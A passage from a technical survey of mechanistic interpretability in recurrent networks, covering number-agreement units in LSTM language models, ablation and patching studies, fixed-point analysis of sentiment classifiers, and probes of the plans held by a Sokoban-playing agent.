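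One of them, unit 1150, had an especially clear trace. Its cell value rises from the subject to the verb and falls sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its weights to the number units are also extreme compared with the other recurrent weights into the same gates. Those to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above average, and those to the input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, it pushes both gates the other way, so the number units can store a new subject's number.

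The two number units also tend to suppress each other, because each has negative values when active and positive weights to the other's input and forget gates. This makes a mixed signal at the verb less likely.

The evidence for this part of the account is mainly traces and weights. The paper gives ablation results for the syntax units only as a group, and each gate also receives input from hundreds of other units. A direct test of the link would be to set unit 1150 to a negative value at *cars* and check whether the number units' input gates open. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) gives some support using another method, which traces the influence of the subject's number through the gates of a multi-layer LSTM. It finds that most of this influence follows a single path, despite a variety of intervening words.

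Unit 1150 also illustrates why an ablation that ruins agreement is poor evidence that the missing unit stored number. A unit that only controls when the number units hold their values would be just as necessary. For units 776 and 988, the traces and output weights provide the missing evidence that they store number. Even a necessary unit may not be enough to determine the verb. A patch could test this by copying the states of units 776 and 988 from *the boy near the car* into *the boys near the car*. If the model then preferred *greets*, those two units would be enough to reverse its choice in that sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues' correction doesn't settle this, because it changed both layers and was not limited to particular units.

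### A second code for short distances

Removing either number unit barely hurt performance on sentences such as *the boy greets* or *the boy probably greets*, so the network must have another way to predict the verb there. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on cell values at the subject, leaving out the two number units, and applied it at every later word. They used only sentences in which the noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject.

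They measured the probability that the probe ranks a random plural-subject sentence above a random singular-subject one, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no information. The score stayed fairly high up to the word *the* before the second noun, then fell to 0 around the noun. As with Giulianelli and colleagues' probes, a score below chance suggests that the rest of the network had switched to the number of the latest noun. The same test on either number unit gave high scores throughout.

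Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units of this kind in the second layer, each with output weights that separate singular from plural verbs. Removing all ten damaged agreement in the easy sentences more than removing ten random units did. The network therefore encodes grammatical number in two ways, and removing one unit at a time would have revealed neither if the tests had used only short sentences.

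Lakretz and colleagues found that when the model chose the wrong verb, the long-range units were still right in almost every case they looked at. They suggest that the short-range units, which follow the latest noun, outweighed the long-range ones. This was an informal observation, and they left the interaction between the two kinds of unit for later work.

Accuracy fell only to 48.0% without unit 776, although the short-range units should then favour the singular verb after *the boys near the car* and push accuracy towards 0. One likely reason is that the singular unit is still intact. Its value is near 0 here, unlike in a sentence with a singular subject, so the network still has some evidence for the plural.

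### Removing several units in 20 Italian models

Removing one unit at a time can understate a unit's importance when other units do the same work, as with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's duplicate cells. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) found a milder version of this problem in Italian models, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They used Gulordava and colleagues' Italian model and trained 19 more on the same text, changing only the random starting weights. All were the same size as the English model. Every model had at least one unit whose removal significantly lowered accuracy, but no single removal lowered it to chance. In the original Italian model, removing unit 815 lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects followed by a plural noun.

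They then ranked the units by how much removing each one alone hurt performance, and removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were removed, and every model reached chance after at most three. Removing more units lowered average accuracy to about 10%, which means the models chose the singular verb in most cases.

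Lakretz and colleagues take that result as evidence that all 20 models default to the singular, as Jumelet and colleagues had found for the English model using attribution. If the models were just copying the noun nearest the verb, they would fail just as often on singular subjects followed by a plural noun, but their accuracy on those sentences stayed higher.

The ranking can miss redundant units. If two units can fully substitute for each other, removing either one alone does no harm, so both would rank near the bottom and the procedure would never remove them together. The results therefore show that removing a few units is enough to disrupt agreement, but not that these are the only units that store number.

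In 19 of the 20 models, the top-ranked unit had gate and cell traces like those in English. Twelve of these units responded to only one grammatical number, and seven encoded singular and plural with opposite signs. Unit 815, for example, holds a positive value for plural subjects and a negative one for singular subjects. Setting such a unit's value to 0 removes the signal without substituting the opposite number.

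Ablation had a similar effect on gender agreement. In *il bambino accanto alla madre è bello* ("the boy next to the mother is handsome"), the adjective must agree with the masculine subject, not the feminine noun before the verb. Removing the top three units reduced average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun and 52% for the reverse. Accuracy did not fall below chance in either case, so these models showed no default gender, although they did show a default number.

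### Predicting errors in nested sentences

If a few number units hold the number of one subject until its verb arrives, they cannot also hold the number of a second subject that comes between the two. The short-range units can help with the second subject only if no other noun separates it from its own verb.

Lakretz and colleagues tested this with four Italian structures, generating 4,096 sentences for each. The table gives English versions. Its results are for sentences in which the two subjects differ in number, and both results concern the second subject's verb, in italics:

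| Structure | Example | Italian model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy *loves* | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy *knows* | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy *observes* avoids | Many errors, but better than chance | More errors than on the outer verb |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers *loves* avoids | Worse than chance | Slightly better than chance |

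The model did better than chance on the outer verb, *avoids*, although more words separate it from its subject. Recordings of unit 815 explain both results. In the nested sentences, the unit stores the outer subject's number until the outer verb, so at the inner verb it still pushes the prediction toward the wrong subject's number. In the successive sentences, it returns to around 0 after the first verb and then stores the second subject's number.

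This is the strongest support for the account so far, because an unusual error was predicted from the mechanism before it was tested. An ordinary loss of memory would lower accuracy on the inner verb towards 50%. Accuracy should fall below 50% only if the network supplies the outer subject's number.

Six units would in principle be enough according to the formula of Hewitt and colleagues, so a lack of capacity does not explain the limit. Lakretz and colleagues note that long nested sentences are rare in the training text, so training did little to teach the model to handle them. They also cite later work in which models trained on artificial sentences nested up to five deep failed on deeper ones.

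The comparison with people used 61 Italian-speaking psychology students. Each read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and reported whether the sentence contained a mistake. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number, and missing it counted as an error. As the model predicted, people missed more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one when the subjects differed in number. Contrary to the model's second prediction, a longer inner dependency did not significantly increase the effect of differing subjects.

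People's accuracy on the inner verb of the long nested sentences was only marginally above chance ($p = 0.028$). The model also has to predict the verb, whereas people judged a verb they had already seen. A reader inclined to answer "correct" would miss many mistakes without having forgotten the subject. The similar order of difficulty for the model and people is therefore weak evidence that people use anything like a few number units.

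### Gender units in French

*Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2025) repeated the search in eight French models, again with two layers of 650 units. Three of the models used the same weights for reading words as for predicting them. The test phrases paired a noun with an adjective or a past participle, as in *la robe avec le sac est bleue* ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where *bleue* has to match the feminine *robe*. In the longer versions of the phrases, 1 to 11 words separated the pair.

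In some phrases with an intervening noun of the other gender, removing a single unit lowered accuracy by more than 40%. This short conference paper gives inconsistent counts of critical units per model: one to five in the abstract, two or three in the results section, and one to three in the table that lists them. Plots for the most closely examined model mark further units with statistically significant effects in particular phrases, so the count evidently depends on how large and how general an effect must be for a unit to qualify as critical.

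In that model, unit 870 mattered for plural nouns and unit 1098 for nouns of either number. Unit 958 mattered when the phrase was long or contained another noun. In recordings, the two gender units, 870 and 1098, hold their values from the noun to the adjective or participle, while unit 958 follows the clause's structure. This resembles the split between number and syntax units in English.

The damage mostly affected agreement with feminine nouns and left masculine agreement largely intact. Sukumaran and colleagues interpret masculine as the default, which the network can produce without a dedicated unit. The Italian models had no such default, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. In Italian, Lakretz and colleagues looked for below-chance accuracy, which is a stronger sign of a default than uneven damage. The languages and test sentences also differed.

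### Swapping the whole cell state

These studies removed units, but Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, transplanted entire cell states. They worked with a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its own output, and added a memory with an LSTM's three gates and usual update. Each step is one pass through the block, not one word. The network adds the gated cell value to the block's output, called the stream. The stream also passes from step to step, so the network can keep information in both the cell and the stream.

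The task was to compute successive rows of 64 bits under Rule 30, a fixed rule with chaotic results. Each new bit depends on the old bit and its two neighbours:

$$x'_i = x_{i-1} \text{ XOR } (x_i \text{ OR } x_{i+1})$$

Kavuncu and Hafez trained three models to compute up to 12 rows and three to compute up to 20. Each model then had to reproduce a row from a given number of steps back, and they changed its cell just before recall.

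Setting the cell to 0 lowered the share of perfectly recalled rows from 86.3% to 58.6% in the 12-row models, and from 67.6% to 38.7% in the 20-row models. The models still got 99% of the bits right when the task was to output the current row, which requires no memory, so an empty cell did not break the recall step.

Freezing the cell during recall and closing its output gate both failed this check, because they reduced accuracy on the current row to between 75% and 93% of bits. With either intervention, the network recalled at most 6.3% of earlier rows perfectly, but much of that damage may be unrelated to memory.

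In models trained only to compute new rows, Kavuncu and Hafez skipped the cell read for a single pass and left the cell's contents intact. By pass 60, no row was correct in any of the 15 models, which included two variants of the design. They attribute the failure to the missing term in the stream, since the block had been trained with a contribution from the cell at every pass.

Zeroing the cell shows that recall depends on it, but not that it contains the row. To test whether it does, Kavuncu and Hafez replaced each input's cell with one from an unrelated input, the donor, and asked the model for an earlier row. The donor share is how often the output matched the donor's correct answer, counting only bits where the two inputs' correct answers differed. A share of 0% means the model returned the original input's row, 100% means it returned the donor's, and 50% means the output carried no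 information about either.

When asked for the row from two steps back, one of the 20-row models output the donor's row with every bit correct for 99.6% of inputs, so the cell must have held that row in a form the model could use. In each of the six models, the output followed the donor to some extent at two to five of the distances the model recalled well. At the other distances, the donor share was between 0% and 7%, so the stream held those rows.

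The distances stored in the cell differed from model to model, even among models with the same design and training data. The highest donor share at any well-recalled distance ranged from 37% to 100%. Kavuncu and Hafez do not know why training assigns a row to the cell in one model and to the stream in another. An accurate description of the cell in the model with the 99.6% result could be wrong for the other five models.

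## Fixed points and slow dynamics

Researchers use ablation and patching to change a state and measure the effect on the output. They can also work out where the whole state would go, from any starting point, if the input were held constant. The fixed points where it would settle are candidates for the network's memories, and how fast it settles shows how long other information lasts.

### How the method works

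Sussillo and Barak published the method in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied it to LSTMs and other text classifiers. Let $s$ be the whole state and $F$ one step of the network, so that $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_t)$. The researcher holds the input at one value $x$, usually a vector of zeros, and looks for states that barely change by minimising

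$$q(s) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert s - F(s, x)\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of coordinates in $s$. Each search starts from a state that the network reached on real data. A state with $q = 0$ is a fixed point, and a state with a very small $q$ is a slow point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted any state with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, which means that a typical coordinate changes by less than 0.0001 per step.

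Near such a point, a linear approximation can stand in for $F$. Its matrix $J$, the Jacobian, records how much each coordinate of the next state changes when one coordinate of the current state changes slightly. Along an eigenvector of $J$, one step multiplies a small displacement by a single number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $n$ steps the displacement is $\lambda^n$ times its original size, so its time constant is

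$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lvert \ln \lvert\lambda\rvert \rvert}.$$

If $|\lambda| < 1$, the displacement shrinks to 37% of its initial size in $\tau$ steps. If $|\lambda| > 1$, the displacement grows and the point repels nearby states. If $\lambda$ is complex, the state also oscillates.

Take one LSTM cell with frozen gates, $f = 0.98$ and $i = 0.1$, and a frozen candidate, $g = 0.2$. Its update is

$$c_{t+1} = 0.98\,c_t + 0.02,$$

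which leaves $c = 1$ unchanged. If the cell starts at 2, the excess of 1 shrinks to 0.98 after one step and to 0.36 after 50. The eigenvalue is 0.98 and the time constant is 49.5 steps. With frozen gates, the eigenvalue is just the forget gate, so the method adds nothing to the half-life formula.

That changes when the gates depend on $h$. Suppose the output gate stays at 0.5 and the unit's own hidden value feeds its forget gate with weight $w$, with the bias set so that $f$ is still 0.98 at $c = 1$. A small rise in $c$ raises $h$ by about 0.21 times as much. The logistic function has a slope of $0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0196$ here, so the forget gate rises by about $0.0041w$ times the original change in $c$. The eigenvalue becomes $0.98 + 0.0041w$:

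| Weight from $h$ to the forget gate | Eigenvalue | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| -3 | 0.968 | 30 steps |
| 0 | 0.980 | 49.5 steps |
| 3 | 0.992 | 130 steps |
| 5 | 1.0006 | none, since displacements grow |

The forget gate has the same value in every row, so someone who only recorded gates would assign all four units the same memory.

For an LSTM, $s$ has to include both $h$ and $c$. With $w = 3$, the full Jacobian for this unit is

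$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.059 \\ 0.206 & 0.012 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the first row and column belong to $c$ and the second to $h$. Its eigenvalues are 0.992 and 0. A researcher who looked only at the effect of $h$ on the next $h$ would find 0.012 and conclude that the unit forgets almost everything in one step.

Leaving out $c$ can also make a changing state look like a fixed point. In a counter whose gates and candidate are all 1, the cell rises by 1 at every step, so the counter has no fixed point. But when the count goes from 5 to 6, $h$ changes by only 0.00008, whose square is below the $10^{-8}$ cutoff.

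If the counter's input gate closes while its forget gate stays at 1, every value of $c$ becomes a fixed point. This is the simplest line attractor, a line of states along which the network can hold a running total. Inputs that open the input gate move the state along the line, and other inputs leave it unchanged. In a larger network, the line can run in any direction through the state space, so no single cell has to hold the total.

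### A running total of sentiment

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and update-gate networks (which have a single gate) to classify reviews as positive or negative. The data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. The traces of its individual units looked hard to interpret, unlike that of the sentiment unit in Radford and colleagues' model. But two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state across 1,000 test reviews, while the states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more. The search found about 500 slow points along a curve that runs in roughly the same direction as the output weights. Since the output is a linear function of the final state, moving along this curve changes the prediction.

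When the researchers started the network from states it had visited and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. At the slow points, the longest time constant was around 1,000 words and the next two were around 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that length, a time constant of 1,000 preserves 84% of a displacement and a time constant of 100 preserves 17%, so very few directions can carry information from the start of a review to its end.

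The linear approximation also shows what each word adds. If a word $x$ arrives $k$ steps before the end, its effect on the final state is approximately

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\, (\ell_a \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x).$$

Here $J^{\text{inp}} x$ is the word's immediate push on the state. For each eigenvalue $\lambda_a$, the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ measures how much of that push will last, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ gives the direction in which it lasts. Suppose a word pushes the state by 2 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.8 and by 0.3 along one with eigenvalue 0.999. After 100 words, the first push has practically vanished, while 0.27 of the second remains. The size of a word's immediate effect is therefore a poor predictor of its influence on the final answer.

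For the slowest direction, the product $\ell_a \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x$ was positive for words such as *great*, negative for words such as *horrible*, and close to zero for neutral words. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve of slow points. Both results held at slow points all along the curve, so a word has a similar effect whatever the running total is. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same arrangement in nearly all combinations of network and dataset. One exception was the simple network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

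The linear account works less well as a replacement for the network. Linearising around the nearest slow point predicted the next state with an error of about 10% of the state vector's length. That error is hard to judge without a baseline, because predicting no change might also do well when the state moves slowly. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so a linear running total is nearly enough for the task, but linearising this LSTM doesn't reproduce its running total accurately enough.

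A running total ignores word order, like a bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds them up. The accuracies, in percent, show how much room this leaves for anything else:

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Simple network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update-gate network | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
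| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

Yelp is the only dataset on which all the gated networks beat the word-count baseline, by about 2 points. On IMDB they all do worse. Yelp is the interesting case because it is not very surprising to find a running total in a network that performs no better than one.

### How "not" and "extremely" change the next word

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the source of the extra accuracy on Yelp, mostly by studying a GRU. When they shuffled the words of each test review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 points, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words classifier. A running total can't explain this drop because it doesn't depend on word order.

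They began with a small artificial language in which words carried scores from -2 to 2, *extremely* doubled the score of the next word, and *not* reversed the sign of the next four. A GRU trained to report the running total developed a line attractor. Words with a score moved the state along the line, while *extremely* pushed it off the line for one step and *not* pushed it off for four. While the state was off the line, the same word had a different effect on the total. Removing the direction most involved in *extremely*, or the two directions most involved in *not*, eliminated that modifier's effect.

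In real reviews, nobody knows in advance which words act this way, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $J^{\text{inp}}$, the GRU's response to the next word. The words with large effects included *not*, *never*, *very* and *definitely* and, less obviously, *two* and *poisoning*. *Zero* also had a large effect, which makes sense for reviews that mention "zero stars".

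Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where these words sent the state. Negations moved it to one part of this plane and intensifiers to another. The state then returned to the line, with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude that the effects last for tens of words, but at these rates less than 10% of the displacement remains after ten words.

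To test whether the GRU depends on these directions, they removed the part of the state along three such directions at every step. Accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words, but in their examples the network still added up the sentiment of ordinary words. Removing three random directions made almost no difference. This is good causal evidence because the damage was specific to the ability the account describes.

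The GRU also gave extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review. Its learned starting state lay off the line and acted like an intensifier. Removing the part of the starting state that lay off the line lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points. The immediate effects of words at the end had less time to fade. Adding 50 blank tokens after each review let them fade and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews.

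The LSTM results are similar but less extensive. Shuffling hurt the LSTM about as much as it hurt the GRU. As in the GRU, *not* and *extremely* pushed the state off the line, and negations and intensifiers occupied different parts of a low-dimensional space. The simple network had no clear space of this kind and barely responded to *not*. The removal tests used GRUs, so the causal evidence does not necessarily apply to the LSTM.

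An LSTM could reverse a word's effect with two units. The first adds 1 for *good* and -1 for *bad*. The second writes the same values, but only when its input gate opens after *not*. The first unit has an output weight of 1 and the second has -2, so after *not*, the word *good* contributes $1 - 2 = -1$ and *bad* contributes $-1 + 2 = 1$. The dynamical analysis describes directions in the state space, so it can't distinguish this circuit from others with the same effect.

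Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested their account by adding its parts to a bag-of-words classifier. They let up to 400 modifier words change the weights of later words, with an effect that faded exponentially, and then added the effects at the start and end of a review. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With modifier words | 95.40 | 90.68 |
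| With modifier words and start and end effects | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the fullest version of the account closes 91% of the gap between bag of words and the GRU and beats the LSTM. On IMDB, it closes about 60% of the gap between bag of words and the LSTM. The remaining gap on IMDB suggests that the LSTM uses something the account leaves out, though a high score doesn't show that the LSTM works the same way.

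### More than two classes

A single running total may not be enough when there are three or more labels. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks on several kinds of classification. They show the shapes formed by the slow points mainly for GRUs and report qualitatively similar results for the other networks. For LSTMs, they combined the cell and hidden values, so 256 units gave 512 coordinates.

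A network that sorts news articles into three topics needs to keep only two totals, because the output probabilities depend only on the differences between the topic scores. Scores of 3, 1 and 0, for example, give the same probabilities as scores of 5, 3 and 2. The slow points accordingly formed a triangle with one corner per topic, and a word such as *football* moved the state towards the sports corner. With $N$ topics, the shape has $N-1$ dimensions. In networks trained on artificial data with up to 10 classes, $N-1$ dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the states.

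| Task | Shape of the slow points | Slow directions |
|---|---|---|
| One of three topics | Triangle | 2 (LSTM) |
| One of four topics | Tetrahedron | 3 (LSTM) |
| One of three star ratings | Part of a plane | 2 (LSTM) |
| One of five star ratings | Part of a plane | 2 (LSTM) |
| Two emotions, each present or absent | Square | 2 (GRU) |

For star ratings, Aitken and colleagues found that the two directions roughly correspond to sentiment and intensity, which is more surprising because a single scale from bad to good would seem to be enough. With both directions, *okay* counts as evidence for three stars, and several uses of *poor* are not equivalent to one *horrible*. Artificial reviews reproduced this pattern well when they had both scores, but not when they had only a sentiment score.

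When the labels are emotions, a text can have both or neither, so the network has to keep a separate total for each. With three such labels in artificial data, the slow points formed a cube.

The researchers could predict the number of dimensions for topics and ratings without looking inside a network. They counted how often each word appeared in each class and measured how many independent patterns the counts contained. The finding therefore goes beyond a description of one trained model. However, the number of dimensions also depended on training, since strong penalties on large weights reduced it and weak ones could increase it. For emotions, the match with artificial data depended on balancing the number of examples per class.

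### What gates do in random networks

Line attractors may be so common in trained networks because gates make slow directions easy to produce. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, studied untrained LSTMs and GRUs with random weights. They used random matrix theory to calculate where the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie.

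The simplest result concerns an LSTM with no input and no candidate bias, for which $c = h = 0$ is a fixed point. Let the weights from $h$ to the candidate have a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is now the number of units. In a large network this fixed point is stable if

$$f + o\,i\,a < 1,$$

with each gate at the value its bias gives it. If all three biases are 0, the gates are 0.5 and the condition is $a < 2$. Raising the forget-gate bias to 4.6 makes $f$ about 0.99, and the condition tightens to $a < 0.04$. With a long memory, even a weak loop through the candidate can make the state grow. Chrono initialisation avoids this by giving the input gate the opposite bias, so that $i$ is about 0.01 and the limit returns to 2.

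Away from this fixed point, larger weights into the forget gates make them more switch-like, which moves more eigenvalues close to 1 and so creates more slow directions. If the forget gates are fully switch-like and have no bias, half of them are exactly 1, and there is one eigenvalue of 1 for every two units. Larger weights into the input and output gates mainly increase the size of the largest eigenvalue, which makes instability more likely.

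These eigenvalues describe a single step, and directions that are slow at one step may not stay slow. If a different random half of the forget gates were open at each step, only about one cell in a thousand would keep its content for ten steps. In *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020) address this problem in a related continuous-time network with an update gate and an output gate. They calculated long-run growth rates as well as eigenvalues at single moments, and found that the slow directions persisted. As the update gate became more switch-like, the network could nearly hold a continuous range of values, over a wide range of settings. Networks without gates usually need precise tuning or special symmetries to do this.

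Random networks can also be chaotic, meaning they never settle, and tiny differences between two states grow until the states have little in common. Can and colleagues mapped when this happens, but only for the GRU. Without biases, a GRU whose recurrent weights have $a$ above 2 is chaotic. Between about 1.41 and 2, it has a stable resting state but can also be chaotic if there are large enough weights into its reset gate, which controls how much of the old state enters the new value. In their preliminary training tests, also on GRUs, networks did better when they started with many slow directions and with $a$ slightly above 2.

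The theory makes line attractors in trained LSTMs less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the line runs along the output weights or why *great* and *horrible* push the state in opposite directions, both of which must come from training.

### Comparing thousands of trained networks

The group behind the sentiment work also tested how much the result of training depends on the architecture. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four architectures, including LSTMs, with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

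One task was to remember three bits. Each of three inputs was usually 0 and occasionally 1 or -1, and the network had to keep reporting the last non-zero value of each. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible combination of remembered values, near the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them, and from these the state could move towards one corner or another.

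The researchers compared the networks in two ways. The first measured how well a linear transformation could match two networks' responses to the same inputs. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function, although they all did the same task well. In some comparisons, a trained network was more similar to an untrained network of the same type than to a trained network of another type.

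The other comparison looked at movement between fixed points and ignored the exact positions of the states. The researchers started each network 100 times near every fixed point, recorded which fixed point it moved to, and drew the results as a graph. These graphs were very similar across architectures. The procedure required every network to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers excluded the fewer than 10% of networks that differed from the most common number. This exclusion makes the agreement look slightly stronger than it was.

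In another task, the network had to turn a constant input into a sine wave of the matching frequency. The common pattern was one fixed point per frequency, in the middle of the oscillation. The linear approximation at that point gave a frequency close to the required one, with small but systematic differences between architectures.

Like an extracted automaton, such a graph shows little about individual cells. An LSTM that keeps each of the three bits in its own cell would have the same graph as one that spreads all three across every unit.

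### Where the picture can fail

In real text the input changes from word to word and is never the zero vector, so a zero-input analysis can overstate how long a cell keeps its content. Suppose a cell's forget gate is 0.98 on a zero input and on most words, but 0.5 on a full stop. The zero-input analysis gives a time constant of 49.5 words. In text with a full stop every 20 words, the cell keeps only 34% of its content after one sentence and 4% after three. Chien and colleagues found that most units in their language model lost earlier context at a full stop.

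Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the sentiment analysis with the average word vector in place of zeros and got the same results. But the average was almost identical to the zero vector, so the same results were to be expected. Holding the input at several common words would be a better test. In their comparison of architectures, they held the inputs that specified the task at their real values and set only the changing inputs to zero. This is sensible when a task has both kinds of input, but ordinary text doesn't separate them. In theoretical work, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a constant input can abruptly push a stable gated network into chaos, which is another reason to test the choice of input.

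Some mechanisms, such as a counter reading a long run of a's, have no fixed point under the relevant input, even though their behaviour is easy to describe.

The search can also find slow points that the network never comes near. Starting it from states the network has visited helps, but the minimisation may still move a state far from where it started. In the sentiment study, the network came almost to rest within a few steps when the input stopped, which is good evidence that it does approach its slow points. Those points still didn't explain all of the computation. The word *not* works by moving the state away from them, and its effect didn't appear in the two directions with the most variation. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found it only by examining how *not* changed the response to the next word.

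Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that adding up evidence cannot by itself solve language modelling or translation, though it may be part of the solution. If their rule for topics applied to a model that chooses among 10,000 words, the slow points would need 9,999 dimensions. The state of the English model in which Lakretz and colleagues found the number units has only 2,600 coordinates, counting $c$ and $h$ in both layers. Related words would need fewer dimensions, but probably still more than the two or three that a researcher could plot.

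## A weight-level account of a network that plays Sokoban

A large state is easier to interpret when each number in it corresponds to a known location. One network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has 19,200 numbers in its state, arranged in a stack of grids that match the game board square by square. This layout has helped researchers trace part of the network's planning to its weights, even though Sokoban is a much harder task than number agreement.

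### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels in these studies are 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, with four boxes and four targets.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained game-playing networks with model-free reinforcement learning. The network receives rewards for progress and learns which moves earn them, without a built-in model of the game to try moves out in first. The design that worked best across their tasks stacks three LSTM layers and runs the whole stack three times, called ticks, before each move.

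The layers are convolutional. Each has 32 channels, and each channel has one unit for every square of the board. Each unit takes its input mainly from the 3 by 3 patch around its own square. All the units in a channel share the same weights, so a rule the channel learns applies on every square. Information spreads by about one square per layer, although a shortcut gives every square a summary of the whole board.

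This convolutional network solved 99% of ordinary test levels, while a version with standard LSTM layers solved 74%. When Guez and colleagues made the convolutional network wait for a few steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed to solve. The standard LSTM did not benefit from waiting. Guez and colleagues took the convolutional network's improvement as one sign that it was planning.

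Guez and colleagues used standard LSTM gates. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy with a different output gate. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later analysed its weights and gave its equations. The forget gate, input gate and candidate have their usual ranges, although the paper writes $i$ for the candidate and $j$ for the input gate. The output gate is

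$$o = \tanh(W_{oe} * e + W_{oh_1} * h_{\text{below}} + W_{oh_2} * h_{\text{prev}} + b_o),$$

where $*$ is a convolution, $e$ is the encoded board, $h_{\text{below}}$ comes from the layer below and $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the layer's own previous hidden state. (The bottom layer receives the top layer's previous hidden state instead of $h_{\text{below}}$.) With $\tanh$ in place of $\sigma$, the gate ranges from -1 to 1. A cell value of 2 and an output gate of -0.5 give a hidden value of -0.48, so this gate can reverse a stored value as well as hide it.

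### Decoded plans and deliberate pauses

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the cell state of another agent of the same design. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from which side. Each probe used only the 32 cell values at that square in one layer.

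These probes did far better than probes on the board itself, and also reading the surrounding squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores its plan for a square mostly at that square. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed routes that grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. Some routes changed after running into an obstacle.

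To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the cell state at each square of the short route, and the direction of the first move at the start of the long route. Doing this in the top layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The 27.8% baseline varied widely between random directions, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it.

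Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study used harder levels. Their network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduced its reward. Most of these cycles began in the first five steps of a level. The researchers suspected that the cycles gave the network time to finish its plan.

The researchers measured the plan's quality with the F1 score of a box-movement probe, which combines precision and recall. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points at matching times outside them. This is weak evidence, because plans were worse at the start of cycles (51.1 against 68.1) and so had more room to improve.

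Two interventions give better evidence. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced each cycle with the same number of idle steps, the network followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Waiting six steps at the start also raised the share of medium levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

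### Channels that hold the plan

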